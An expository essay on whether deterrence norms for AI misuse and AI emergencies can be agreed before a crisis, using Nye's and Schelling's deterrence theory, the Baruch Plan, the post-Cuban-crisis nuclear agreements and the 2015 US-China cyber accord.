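# Deterrence norms for AI misuse and emergencies, and whether they can be agreed before a crisis

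## What a deterrence norm is and what makes one credible

A deterrence norm is a shared rule about conduct its parties will not tolerate, together with an expectation that a breach will bring a response. The best-known example is the taboo on nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since 1945. Governments and artificial intelligence (AI) companies now face the question of what such rules would be for AI misuse and AI emergencies. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to cause harm. AI emergencies are serious, fast-moving harms or threats involving an AI system, whether or not anyone intended them. The rules could come before the first such emergency or only after it.

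A norm is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct, legally binding or not, and many norms have no threat behind them. Many threats also enforce no shared rule, as when a state draws a red line alone by stating a limit and promising a response if anyone crosses it. That limit becomes a norm only once other states come to expect it too.

### Four ways to discourage an act

The political scientist Joseph Nye set out the main options in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), an article about cyberattacks. He defines deterrence as dissuading someone from an act by making them believe they will lose more than they expect to gain. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty after the act, while deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. Defence against nuclear attack was so difficult that Cold War strategists mostly gave up on denial, and people came to treat deterrence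 and retaliation as near synonyms. Nye thinks this is misleading. The United States has aimed to prevent nuclear attack totally, but it tries to deter most hostile acts in cyberspace roughly as it tries to deter crime, imperfectly and with a mix of tools.

Denial is also part of deterrence. Good defences use up an attacker's time and money, and a target that can recover quickly makes an attack look futile. These measures stop most unsophisticated attackers, but a major intelligence service will probably still get in.

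Nye adds two means of deterrence that the classical theory left out, entanglement and norms. Entanglement is interdependence that makes an attacker hurt itself. In 2009 the Chinese military urged Beijing to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for arms sales to Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out what this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank. Entanglement does little to deter North Korea, which has few economic ties to lose. Norms deter because breaking them damages a state's reputation. A state that used a nuclear weapon in a minor conflict with a weaker opponent would lose standing and influence even if nobody struck back. Purists object that only punishment, or at most punishment and denial, counts as deterrence. Nye regards this as mainly a semantic question, and for practical purposes he seems right, because a government deciding whether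 to attack will consider the damage to its reputation whatever theorists call it.

### The basic condition

Nye's definition turns into arithmetic easily enough. Let G be what a would-be violator expects to gain, p the chance that others correctly attribute the act to it, q the chance that they then respond, and C the cost of their response to the violator. Deterrence by punishment holds when

p × q × C > G.

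If G = 100, p = 0.5, q = 0.4 and C = 300, the expected cost is 60 and deterrence fails, even though the penalty is three times the gain. If p rises to 0.9, the expected cost becomes 108 and deterrence holds. The break-even value of p is about 0.83, so even fairly reliable attribution (p = 0.8) would not be enough. Because the factors multiply, one low factor can make deterrence fail even when the others are high. If q were 0.3, for example, even certain attribution would yield an expected cost of only 90.

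Increasing a penalty can weaken deterrence, because people doubt that anyone will carry out a wildly disproportionate threat. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, any C above 500 would be enough if q stayed fixed, but q depends on C. If doubling the penalty from 300 to 600 makes responders hesitate, so that q drops to 0.15, the expected penalty falls from 60 to 45.

The other three means enter the condition at different points. Denial reduces the chance s that the attack succeeds, so the expected gain shrinks to s × G. Entanglement adds a cost E that lands on the attacker whether or not anybody identifies it. A norm adds a reputational cost R, which requires attribution but no retaliation. The fuller condition is

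p × q × C + p × R + E > s × G.

In the earlier failing case, punishment contributed 60. Suppose a norm adds a reputational cost of 30, better defences cut the chance of success to 0.7, and there is no entanglement. The left side is now 75 and the right side 70, so deterrence holds without better forensics or a threat of harsher punishment.

Cyber strategists have been troubled most by attribution, which means establishing who carried out an act and with what confidence. Attackers can route their traffic through several countries, hire proxies or plant false clues. When hackers took 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, many observers blamed Russia, but the US Justice Department later identified a criminal gang. Nye nonetheless treats attribution as a matter of degree and points out that different audiences need different amounts of it. A defending government wants high confidence before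 it retaliates, and it can draw on spies as well as network data. The attacker cannot know how well it hid its role. The public also needs persuading, which can mean exposing intelligence sources. After North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, many technical experts doubted the US government's account. Their doubts eased after a press leak exposed the source of its evidence, suggesting that American intelligence had access to North Korean networks.

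### Why anyone would believe the threat

The factor q depends largely on motive. Once the forbidden act has happened, the threat has failed, and carrying it out usually has some downside for the responder, so the responder needs a reason to follow through. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), gave what is still the standard answer. A state's threat to fight if attacked is easy to explain, because the state may only be announcing what it would do anyway. A threat is harder to explain when the threatener would have no wish to carry it out, either before the event or after it.

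Schelling's solution is commitment, which means visibly and irreversibly giving up one's own freedom of choice. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Insisting on the lower price may not convince the seller. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, and the seller could see that he would refuse to pay it.

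States can make a threat more credible by signing a defence treaty, stationing a token force that could not escape an invasion, or handing the decision to someone whose job depends on carrying out the threat. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sorts these devices into three groups: reducing one's freedom of action, altering future payoffs, and manipulating risk. He also argues that, contrary to a common view, a credible threat need not hurt the target more than the party making it. In Schelling's example, a driver threatens to smash his new car into another driver's old one, and the threat works if the other driver believes him.

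Among the ways to make a threat credible, reputation matters most for norms. Punishing one breach may hurt a state but still benefit it overall, because others will find its next threat easier to believe. When several states publicly endorse a rule, each stands to lose some reputation if it doesn't defend that rule. Schelling adds that a state can pledge its reputation only in public, where others can see both its original position and the outcome. This condition is harder to meet for AI, because private companies build the leading systems and keep much about them secret. Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, identifies this opacity as a basic obstacle to judging a rival's capability and intent.

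Schelling also advises drawing a line at a point that differs in kind from its neighbours, because commitments hold best there. A union can convincingly insist on $2.00 an hour, or on a principle such as profit sharing, but not on $2.07½, since a slightly lower figure would do nearly as well.

Schelling's main case is the nuclear taboo. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled that by the end of the 1950s some nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Some military planners saw no reason to treat these small weapons as special, but the taboo covered them anyway. One argument for keeping them under it was that a rule against all nuclear weapons sets a clear limit, whereas allowing small ones leaves no natural place to stop. John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, had wanted to get rid of the taboo as early as 1953, and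 President Eisenhower approved a document declaring nuclear weapons to be as available for use as other munitions. Schelling attributed the taboo's survival to the fact that tacit conventions are sometimes harder to destroy than written ones, because they exist in people's minds "rather than on destructible paper".

The record does not cleanly separate how much of this restraint came from the taboo and how much from fear of retaliation. The Soviet war in Afghanistan is useful evidence because the Afghan resistance had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the Soviet Union still accepted a damaging and humiliating failure without using its own. Schelling takes this as proof that Moscow had absorbed the taboo. He is more cautious about how sturdy the taboo was. He does not claim to know whether it would have recovered if President Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea, and he notes that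 officials who dislike such a taboo may try to weaken it on minor occasions so that it does not constrain them on a major one.

### Misperception and reassurance

A potential attacker has to estimate every quantity in the condition. If the true value of p is 0.9 but the attacker believes it is 0.5, the attacker expects a penalty of 60 and goes ahead because it hopes to gain 100. The true expected penalty is 108, so on average both sides end up worse off than if the attacker had known the true value of p.

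The political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) described how misperception can make dangerous policies look safe to leaders. It can also convince them, late in a deep conflict, that war is inevitable and that striking first is the only way to limit the damage. A clearer threat helps when an aggressor underestimates a defender's willingness to fight, but when two states each exaggerate the other's hostility, it confirms their fears. Misperception can also produce restraint. In an earlier article, Jervis used the term "self-deterrence" for actors who hold back because of dangers they have imagined. His example is Britain's fear that a world war would open with Germany destroying London.

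A threat therefore has to come with a promise not to punish an adversary that complies. Lonergan, following Schelling, lists this reassurance among the requirements of deterrence, and the adversary must believe it. Suppose the rival in the successful case, where going ahead has an expected cost of 108, sees a one-in-ten chance of suffering the same 300 even if it complies. Compliance then has an expected cost of 30, so holding back saves the rival only 78. That is less than the 100 it would gain by going ahead, and deterrence fails. Lonergan sees a particular difficulty here for AI. Handing military decisions to an AI system may make a threat more credible, but a rival who doubts that anyone can call the system off has little reason to believe that complying will keep it safe.

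### Misuse, threatening systems and accidents

Deterrence assumes that someone weighs an act and chooses it. This fits deliberate misuse well, because the attacker wants the result and a threat of punishment bears directly on the choice. The usual weak point is attribution, or identifying the attacker. Success also depends heavily on who the attacker is. Large states have much to lose and would struggle to hide it from retaliation. Nye considers criminals deterrable too, since police can discourage some without catching all of them, but he sees little hope of deterring people who are ready to die for a cause.

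When someone builds a system that rivals find threatening, the rivals often know who is building it but are uncertain what has been built and how far along it is. Lonergan doubts that states can deter such development. A state cannot easily make a clear threat against a future capability it cannot describe, and development may never plainly cross a line. The expected gain may also be enormous. If G rises from 100 to 1,000 while C stays at 300, no values of p and q are enough to deter the builder, since neither can exceed 1. The work has often already begun, so a demand to halt it looks less like deterrence, which preserves the status quo, than what strategists call compellence, which tries to change conduct already under way. Lonergan does think that a credible ability to put data centres, energy supplies or access to advanced chips at risk could influence a rival. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,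 a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, depends on such leverage. Lonergan finds it more plausible, however, to deter particular uses of AI.

Unintended harm fits the basic condition worst of all. Nobody gains from an accident, so there is no G to outweigh. A penalty can influence only the decision to skip precautions, which saves the operator money or time. Suppose precautions would cut the chance of a serious accident from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. With the earlier values, at which deterrence succeeded, an accident brings an expected penalty of 108, so precautions save the operator 0.08 × 108, or about 8.6. The threat alone would therefore not justify spending 10 on precautions, even though the same penalty deterred an attack worth 100.

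Harsh penalties for accidents also give the operator a reason to conceal what happened, which lowers p and deprives everyone else of a warning. The victim may not be able to tell an accident from an attack. Nye cites two scholars of attribution, Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, who noted that a minor power outage could be a warning shot, a failed major attack or a side effect of reconnaissance. Duties to take care, notify others and help contain the damage are therefore likely to reduce unintended harm more than a threat of retaliation would.

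### Candidate rules for AI

Six rules are worth testing as possible AI deterrence norms:

- Nobody uses AI to attack nuclear command systems or critical infrastructure.
- A human being authorizes any major cyberattack.
- States take responsibility for the actions of those operating from their territory.
- Whoever discovers a serious AI incident promptly notifies those it may affect.
- No state makes a bid for decisive superiority through AI.
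- Developers refuse service to attackers.

The rule on nuclear command and infrastructure follows Nye's suggestion for cyberspace, where a weapon may differ from an innocent program by a single line of code. Since states can hardly ban such a weapon or verify its absence, he proposes a taboo on certain targets. Software with many civilian uses raises the same problem. Nuclear command also has the kind of sharp boundary that Schelling looked for, whereas there will be arguments about what counts as "critical infrastructure".

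The other rules also have weaknesses. An outsider who sees a cyberattack cannot easily tell whether a person approved it. "Prompt" needs to be defined as a number of hours, and "decisive superiority" is far from a bright line because every lead is a matter of degree. If states are responsible for their territory, a victim need only prove where the attack came from and what the government there did about it, not who gave the order. Refusal of service works mostly by denial. It takes a tool away from the attacker, so it needs no threat of retaliation, provided that the attacker cannot get an equivalent tool elsewhere.

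### The timing problem

Rules of this kind may be easiest to agree on before a crisis, because the parties do not yet know which of them a rule will help. A state that might turn out to be the victim has reason to accept limits on itself.

Suppose two states expect a new AI capability. Whichever gets it first will gain 100, and the other will lose 150. Each thinks its chances are even. Without a rule, each expects to lose 25 on average (half of 100 minus half of 150), so a reliable ban is worth 25 to each. If each would lose 10 by complying, both should sign.

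States may still refuse to sign if they disagree about whether the danger is real. A government that sees only a 10 per cent chance of the capability arriving values the ban at 2.5, less than the 10 it would give up by signing. In this example, a state would have to put the chance above 40 per cent to benefit from signing. A crisis can settle the disagreement, but it may also reveal who is ahead, and the leader would then be giving up a known advantage of 100. Agreement is easiest when both sides take the danger seriously and neither is sure of winning, but such a period may not occur or last long. A state that already believes it is ahead will behave like a known leader even before a crisis.

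People disagree deeply about how dangerous AI is, and Lonergan describes persistent uncertainty about how fast it will advance and what armed forces will be able to do with it. The older taboos did not have this difficulty because they formed after people had seen the weapons used. States prohibited the use of chemical weapons in 1925, after the gas attacks of the First World War. The nuclear taboo formed over the years after Hiroshima. Schelling could not recall anyone early in the Korean War giving much weight to preserving a tradition of non-use. By 1964, after the Cuban missile crisis had hardened attitudes in Washington, President Johnson was speaking of "19 peril-filled years" without a nuclear attack as something of value in itself.

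Restraint can also start before anyone will agree to it. During the 1960s the Soviet government officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, but it spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs. NATO was also building up its conventional forces. Schelling regards this as arms control, as real as a treaty, because the spending made sense only if both sides thought they might fight without nuclear weapons.

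## Nuclear weapons: the rules that followed the Cuban missile crisis

In 1946, after Hiroshima but before the arms race, the United States tried to settle rules for nuclear weapons while it was still the only country that had any. American officials had reason to think their lead would be short. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode written partly with AI in mind, describes a September 1944 memo in which two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

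### The Baruch Plan

A State Department committee produced the first version in March 1946, relying on consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They did not think inspectors alone could police national atomic industries, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread these plants among several countries so that no single state would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed.

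Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, left more of the industry in private hands and added penalties. His speech of 14 June, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), reads like an attempt to raise all three factors of deterrence by punishment at once. Violations would be easier to detect because anyone other than the authority seen doing dangerous work would be in breach. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences ranging from possessing a bomb to obstructing the authority, and he wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to lose their veto over it. He warned that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate.

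The Soviet Union objected to the veto clause, but the order of the steps was at least as serious a problem. The Soviet Union would have to open its uranium resources to a survey at the start, and it could not take back what the surveyors learned. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could still withdraw and keep its weapons.

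Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. States would ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons within three months, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. According to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet side complained that Baruch's plan "postponed everything essential" and accused the Americans of losing interest in inspection as soon as Moscow offered some. The Americans did not want to disarm first because, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains, they saw Soviet troops as a threat to eastern Europe while their own conventional forces were rapidly demobilizing.

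A fairer sequence might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe judge its failure overdetermined, and they argue that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government was not interested in the proposals. The quarrel over the veto probably did not matter either, since the only real sanction against a great power was war, and no voting rule could make that threat more believable. The commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*), but the plan went no further.

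### October 1962, by telegram and radio

Sixteen years later the Soviet Union had the bomb but few missiles that could reach America. A US intelligence estimate of September 1961 put the number at 10 to 25. Chang and Kornbluh's detailed chronology, *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1998), gives this weakness as perhaps the main reason Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba. He also wanted to deter an American invasion of the island and to answer the American missiles in Turkey. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October 1962.

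On the morning of 24 October, Kennedy's crisis committee heard that Soviet ships near the blockade line showed no sign of stopping and that a submarine had moved between two of them. Most of the Soviet ships bound for Cuba had apparently already slowed or turned around. The first report of this reached the committee at 10:25, and Kennedy told the navy to intercept nothing for at least an hour.

Diplomatic messages took far longer. Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), reached the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). Embassy staff translated it and cabled it in four parts, and the White House received it at 9:15 that night, eleven and a half hours after delivery. Khrushchev offered to send no more arms if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and said his military specialists could then leave. He also wrote that exchanging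 opinions "at such a distance" would add little to what the two sides had already told each other.

The next morning, Radio Moscow broadcast a new message demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. The historian Serhii Plokhy, in the JFK Library's *Black Saturday*, thinks Khrushchev saw that no invasion had happened, concluded that the Americans had lost their nerve, and decided to demand more. Kennedy's advisers had been reading the first letter alongside an offer from Aleksandr Fomin, the KGB's station chief in Washington, to remove the missiles in Cuba under UN supervision. They assumed that Fomin was speaking for the Kremlin, but later Soviet accounts indicate that nobody in Moscow had authorized him. Walter Lippmann had also suggested in a newspaper column that the missiles in Turkey be traded for those in Cuba, and many people on both sides mistook this for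 a hint from the White House.

Military events were just as easy to misread. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane on their own authority, and Kennedy's advisers assumed that Moscow had ordered it as an escalation. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska because of a navigational error, and the American fighters that took off to help it apparently carried nuclear missiles. In a letter to Kennedy the next day, quoted in Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), Khrushchev asked whether the Soviet Union might not easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. The US Navy also dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Khrushchev read a cable from Fidel Castro as a request for a nuclear first strike. Castro later insisted that the cable had been mistranslated and that he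 had meant a response to an invasion.

By the end both leaders were negotiating through the news media. Kennedy gave his letter of 27 October to the press to save time. Khrushchev announced over Radio Moscow the next day that he was withdrawing the missiles, and Kennedy (1962) answered before the official text had reached him. Broadcasting was quick, but Kennedy could not use it for the concession he most wanted to hide, the removal of US missiles from Turkey. His brother Robert had privately assured the Soviet ambassador that this would happen. A fast, private channel would have helped, but it would not have solved every problem, because some of the most dangerous acts of 27 October were not ordered by either leader.

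### Four agreements and their actual duties

The two governments signed the Hotline Agreement on 20 June 1963. Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) provides for teleprinters, although popular accounts often describe a telephone. A cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each government had to keep its own end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Neither had to use the line, answer a message or tell the truth. The Americans had argued beforehand against listing every situation in which a leader might use the line, and the agreement mentions only a "time of emergency". During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the line to explain the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean.

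The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. It also forbids the parties to help anyone else carry out a banned test. The treaty provides for no inspectors, because other countries could usually detect a test in the open from its fallout. A party can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. France and China refused to join, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The three original parties have never gone back to atmospheric tests, although leaks from underground explosions caused complaints. But the treaty did not slow the development of weapons much, and both superpowers carried out more tests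 after signing it than before.

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union added the Accidents Measures Agreement, which covers events that may be unintended. Each party must maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized launches. It must immediately notify the other of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could start a war, and if the weapon is its own, try to make it harmless. The parties must also warn each other if their early-warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, when this could create a risk of nuclear war. They must give advance notice of missile launches that will travel beyond their own territory towards the other party. On the same day they agreed to modernize the hotline, the designated channel for such urgent messages.

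The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 governs the daily behaviour of naval crews. American and Soviet ships had been shadowing and harassing each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Under the agreement, ships must stay far enough apart to avoid a collision. Crews must not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks or shine searchlights onto their bridges, and pilots must not stage mock attacks on the ships. The agreement sets no minimum distance, so it lacks the kind of bright line that Schelling recommended. It relies instead on captains' judgment and on an annual meeting where the two navies go through each other's complaints. The agreement lasted, but it did not end deliberate confrontation. In 1988, Soviet vessels bumped two American warships that had entered waters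 the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

None of the four agreements specifies a punishment. A government that broke one risked only that the other would stop complying, complain publicly or trust it less in the next emergency. The agreements lasted decades longer than Baruch's proposal, although he had thought a treaty without penalties would be worthless. They required much less of governments than his proposal did, and breaking any one of them would not by itself have given either side a decisive advantage.

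### Did the crisis cause the rules?

The idea of a hotline predates the Cuban missile crisis, although the State Department's official history, *Cuban Missile Crisis*, presents the hotline as a result of it. The Soviet Union had proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and experts met in Geneva in 1958 without reaching a conclusion. In April 1962 the United States included rapid communications between heads of government in a draft disarmament treaty. The Soviet Union added a similar proposal to its own draft on 16 July, three months before the crisis. Both governments had therefore accepted the principle of a hotline, but the Soviet proposal was inseparable from a programme of general disarmament, and they had not agreed on the other terms.

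On 12 December 1962, American negotiators proposed a communications link as one of several measures that the two sides could adopt together or separately. The two sides agreed to this hotline just over six months later. The idea predated the crisis, but the crisis probably persuaded both governments to stop holding back a useful measure for the sake of a larger bargain. Kennedy (1963) described the hotline as a "limited but practical step", and its limited scope made agreement possible.

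The test ban has a similar history, but there are more competing explanations for it. Talks began in 1958. In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered a choice between a complete ban with inspections and a partial one without them, and the Soviet Union rejected both. Khrushchev was still corresponding with Kennedy in late September about reaching an agreement by the start of 1963. After the missile crisis ended on 28 October, each leader proposed returning to disarmament. Kennedy's reply, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, gave priority to a test ban.

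Even then they could not settle their long dispute over verification. The Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States lowered its demand only to seven. They signed the partial ban because it required no inspections. The year 1963 was also a convenient time to move testing underground, because the public was alarmed about fallout, Moscow's quarrel with China was worsening, and both sides had just completed large test series. It is hard to say how much of the change was due to the Cuban crisis.

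The later agreements owe less to the crisis. The Accidents Measures Agreement came nine years afterward, and negotiators worked it out alongside the strategic arms talks of 1969–72. Collisions at sea explain the naval agreement more directly. They were small shocks, but they happened often enough for both navies to see what harm a rule would prevent. Governments also agreed on some rules without any comparable shock, including the Outer Space Treaty's 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

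### Mutual deterrence and the taboo

These agreements reduced the danger of misunderstanding, but they did not forbid a nuclear attack. Fear of retaliation did more to prevent one. In his letter of 26 October, Khrushchev told Kennedy that if the Soviet Union attacked, the United States would respond in the same way.

Mutual assured destruction means that each side can devastate the other even after a surprise attack. It depends on a second-strike force, the weapons that would survive such an attack. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a first strike destroys 95 per cent of them. Fifty are left, and if four in five get through, the attacker could lose forty cities. If the country had only 20 warheads, losing the same share would leave it with one. Missile submarines made a second-strike force much more likely to survive because an attacker could not find them all. Robert McNamara, the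 US Secretary of Defense, concluded in the late 1960s that the ability to kill between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry would be enough to deter an attack.

It also helped that very few states had the weapons, so a victim would almost certainly know who had launched a missile. Tests gave governments convincing evidence that a rival's bombs worked. American aircraft, for example, had detected the first Soviet test from radioactive debris in the air. In the earlier notation, the chance of correct attribution was close to one, and retaliation would have been so destructive that even a doubtful threat of it could outweigh any gain from attacking.

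This kind of deterrence discouraged states from using nuclear weapons but left them free to build them. It also gave them a reason to build more, since a small or exposed force might not survive an attack. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to over 10,000 by 1959. Britain, France and China had all tested a weapon by 1964. Before China's first test, American officials discussed attacking its nuclear facilities but decided against it.

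Fear of retaliation cannot explain every case of restraint, such as the Soviet Union's non-use of nuclear weapons in Afghanistan. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral belief that using the weapons would be wrong developed alongside deterrence. She attributes this taboo partly to pressure from anti-nuclear movements and non-nuclear states. She finds little sign of it in 1945 but a growing influence on American decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War.

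The Gulf War shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. Colin Powell, then the most senior US military officer, later recalled that the Secretary of Defense had asked him to study nuclear options. His staff found that seriously damaging a single Iraqi division in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Powell showed the secretary the analysis and then had it destroyed. He was plainly uncomfortable with the idea, but the weapons would also have been of little use.

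Critics give more weight to self-interest. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), calls non-use a tradition rather than a taboo. He argues that states maintain it largely because breaking it would damage their reputations and encourage others to follow. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether they would prefer a nuclear or a conventional strike on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. This is evidence against a deep taboo among the American public, but less direct evidence against one among officials.

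Luck is another possible explanation, and the events of 27 October partly support it. If the chance of a nuclear attack had been 1 per cent every year since 1945, the world would still have had about a 44 per cent chance of avoiding one for the 81 years to 2026. At 3 per cent a year, that chance falls to about 8 per cent. The record of restraint makes a high annual risk unlikely, but it cannot show that the risk was negligible.

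### What carries over to AI

In 1962 Kennedy could write to Khrushchev, who had the authority to withdraw the missiles, and American aircraft could photograph the sites as crews dismantled them. Neither condition has a close equivalent in AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies do most AI development, that the technology is already in wide commercial use, and that outsiders can verify nuclear activity more easily than AI activity. Anyone can copy an open-weight model (one whose parameters have been published), and no government can recall the copies. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the pictures do not show what its computers are doing. A ban on dangerous training therefore could not rely on remote detection, as the test ban did, and would face a dispute closer to the one over inspections in 1946.

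Retaliation is also harder to apply to AI, because a missile can be traced to its source, while a cyberattack that uses a copied model may not be. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that extra nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state has a secure second strike, while AI has no obvious point after which further advances matter little. McNamara could decide when the United States had enough weapons, but a government that thinks the next advance in AI might be decisive has no comparable reason to stop.

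The communication rules are easier to apply to AI because they don't require counting weapons or seeing inside the other side's laboratories. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. War on the Rocks (2026) treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce the risk of misreading a rival, and warns that governments can easily abandon such measures. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one of them in 2023. A direct line between governments would also help little if the company running an AI system noticed a problem first and was slow to tell its own government.

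The Accidents Measures Agreement may be the closest precedent for an AI emergency, since it requires notification of an unexplained event even if no one has established blame. Its duty to make a weapon harmless is harder to apply to AI. In 1971 that duty could fall on the weapon's owner, but it may take days to identify the owner of a copied AI model running on rented computers in several countries.

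## Cyber operations: the 2015 US–China accord and the UN rules

In 2015, governments tried two ways of making rules for hacking. That summer, experts from 20 countries agreed on a broad list of norms at the United Nations, with no penalty for breaking them. In September, after Washington threatened sanctions, the United States and China agreed on a narrow ban on stealing commercial secrets. Both agreements lacked the near-certain attribution that supported nuclear deterrence.

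### Charges, a sanctions order and a state visit

In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security company that FireEye later bought, published evidence tracing years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese military. Leading members of Congress backed the findings, and China's foreign ministry called them unfounded. According to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), the exposure gave Washington a chance to confront Beijing. Washington lost that chance within months, when the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about America's own hacking.

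Washington tried again in May 2014, when the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies, the first such commercial hacking charges against any foreign government's personnel. In one alleged theft, an officer took pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was negotiating with a Chinese state company over nuclear plants. China denied the charges and withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues. The officers stayed in China, beyond the reach of American courts, so the charges did more to signal a high p, the chance of correct attribution, than to punish the officers.

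On 1 April 2015, President Obama signed an order that increased the possible penalties by letting the Treasury freeze the American property of people and companies behind serious cyberattacks, and of companies that knowingly used stolen trade secrets. The threat was greater for large Chinese exporters, which have bank accounts and customers to lose in the United States, than for military hackers, who may own nothing there.

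At the end of August, the *Washington Post* reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September, Obama called the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. He also told American business leaders that he was preparing measures that would seriously strain relations if China did not resolve the matter. A senior Chinese envoy, Meng Jianzhu, had already spent several days negotiating in Washington. President Xi Jinping's state visit, due the following week, gave both governments a deadline. Obama had publicly staked his reputation, as Schelling advised, and Xi had good reason to keep sanctions from overshadowing his visit.

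### What the accord covered

In the accord, as set out in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), each government agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking intended to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The two sides also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of the responses, and a hotline would handle requests that stalled.

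Obama kept the threat of sanctions in place. At his joint news conference with Xi, he said the question now was whether actions would follow words, and that he would use sanctions against hackers where he had proof. In the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama also recounts Xi's caveat that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, but wanted an assurance that the Chinese government was not sponsoring the thefts and would act against private hackers when it learned of them.

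The ban did not cover most spying. A few months earlier, the US government had discovered that hackers had taken the personnel records of about 21.5 million people from one of its agencies, and officials suspected China. That theft would not have violated the accord, because governments want such records for intelligence. The United States gave up little by signing, since Obama maintained that it did not hack for commercial gain. China agreed to give up some spying but could continue the espionage that mattered most to its security. The gain it had to forgo (G in the earlier notation) was therefore fairly small, so a moderate threat might be enough.

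Because the rule was so narrow, whether a theft broke it depended on the motive. FireEye found Chinese groups collecting files on navigation software, which could help either a missile designer or a commercial rival. An investigator in the victim's network might see the files being copied out but not who used them in China.

China made a similar pledge to Britain in October 2015, and G20 leaders endorsed the same rule in November. By then the rule, which had begun as an American red line, was closer to a norm.

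### FireEye's count

FireEye examined whether the accord had changed anything by reviewing the activity, from early 2013 to May 2016, of 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or worked in the Chinese state's interests. Its data came from breach investigations, monitoring of clients' networks and its security products, so the figures reflected who its customers were. It found 262 compromises, which it defined as successful entries into a victim's network from outside, and 182 of them were in the United States.

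The monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). This matches the 90 per cent fall over two years reported in Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. FireEye had been tracking some 60 to 70 groups in 2013, but the two counts are only loosely comparable because FireEye may not have detected all of those groups in company networks that year.

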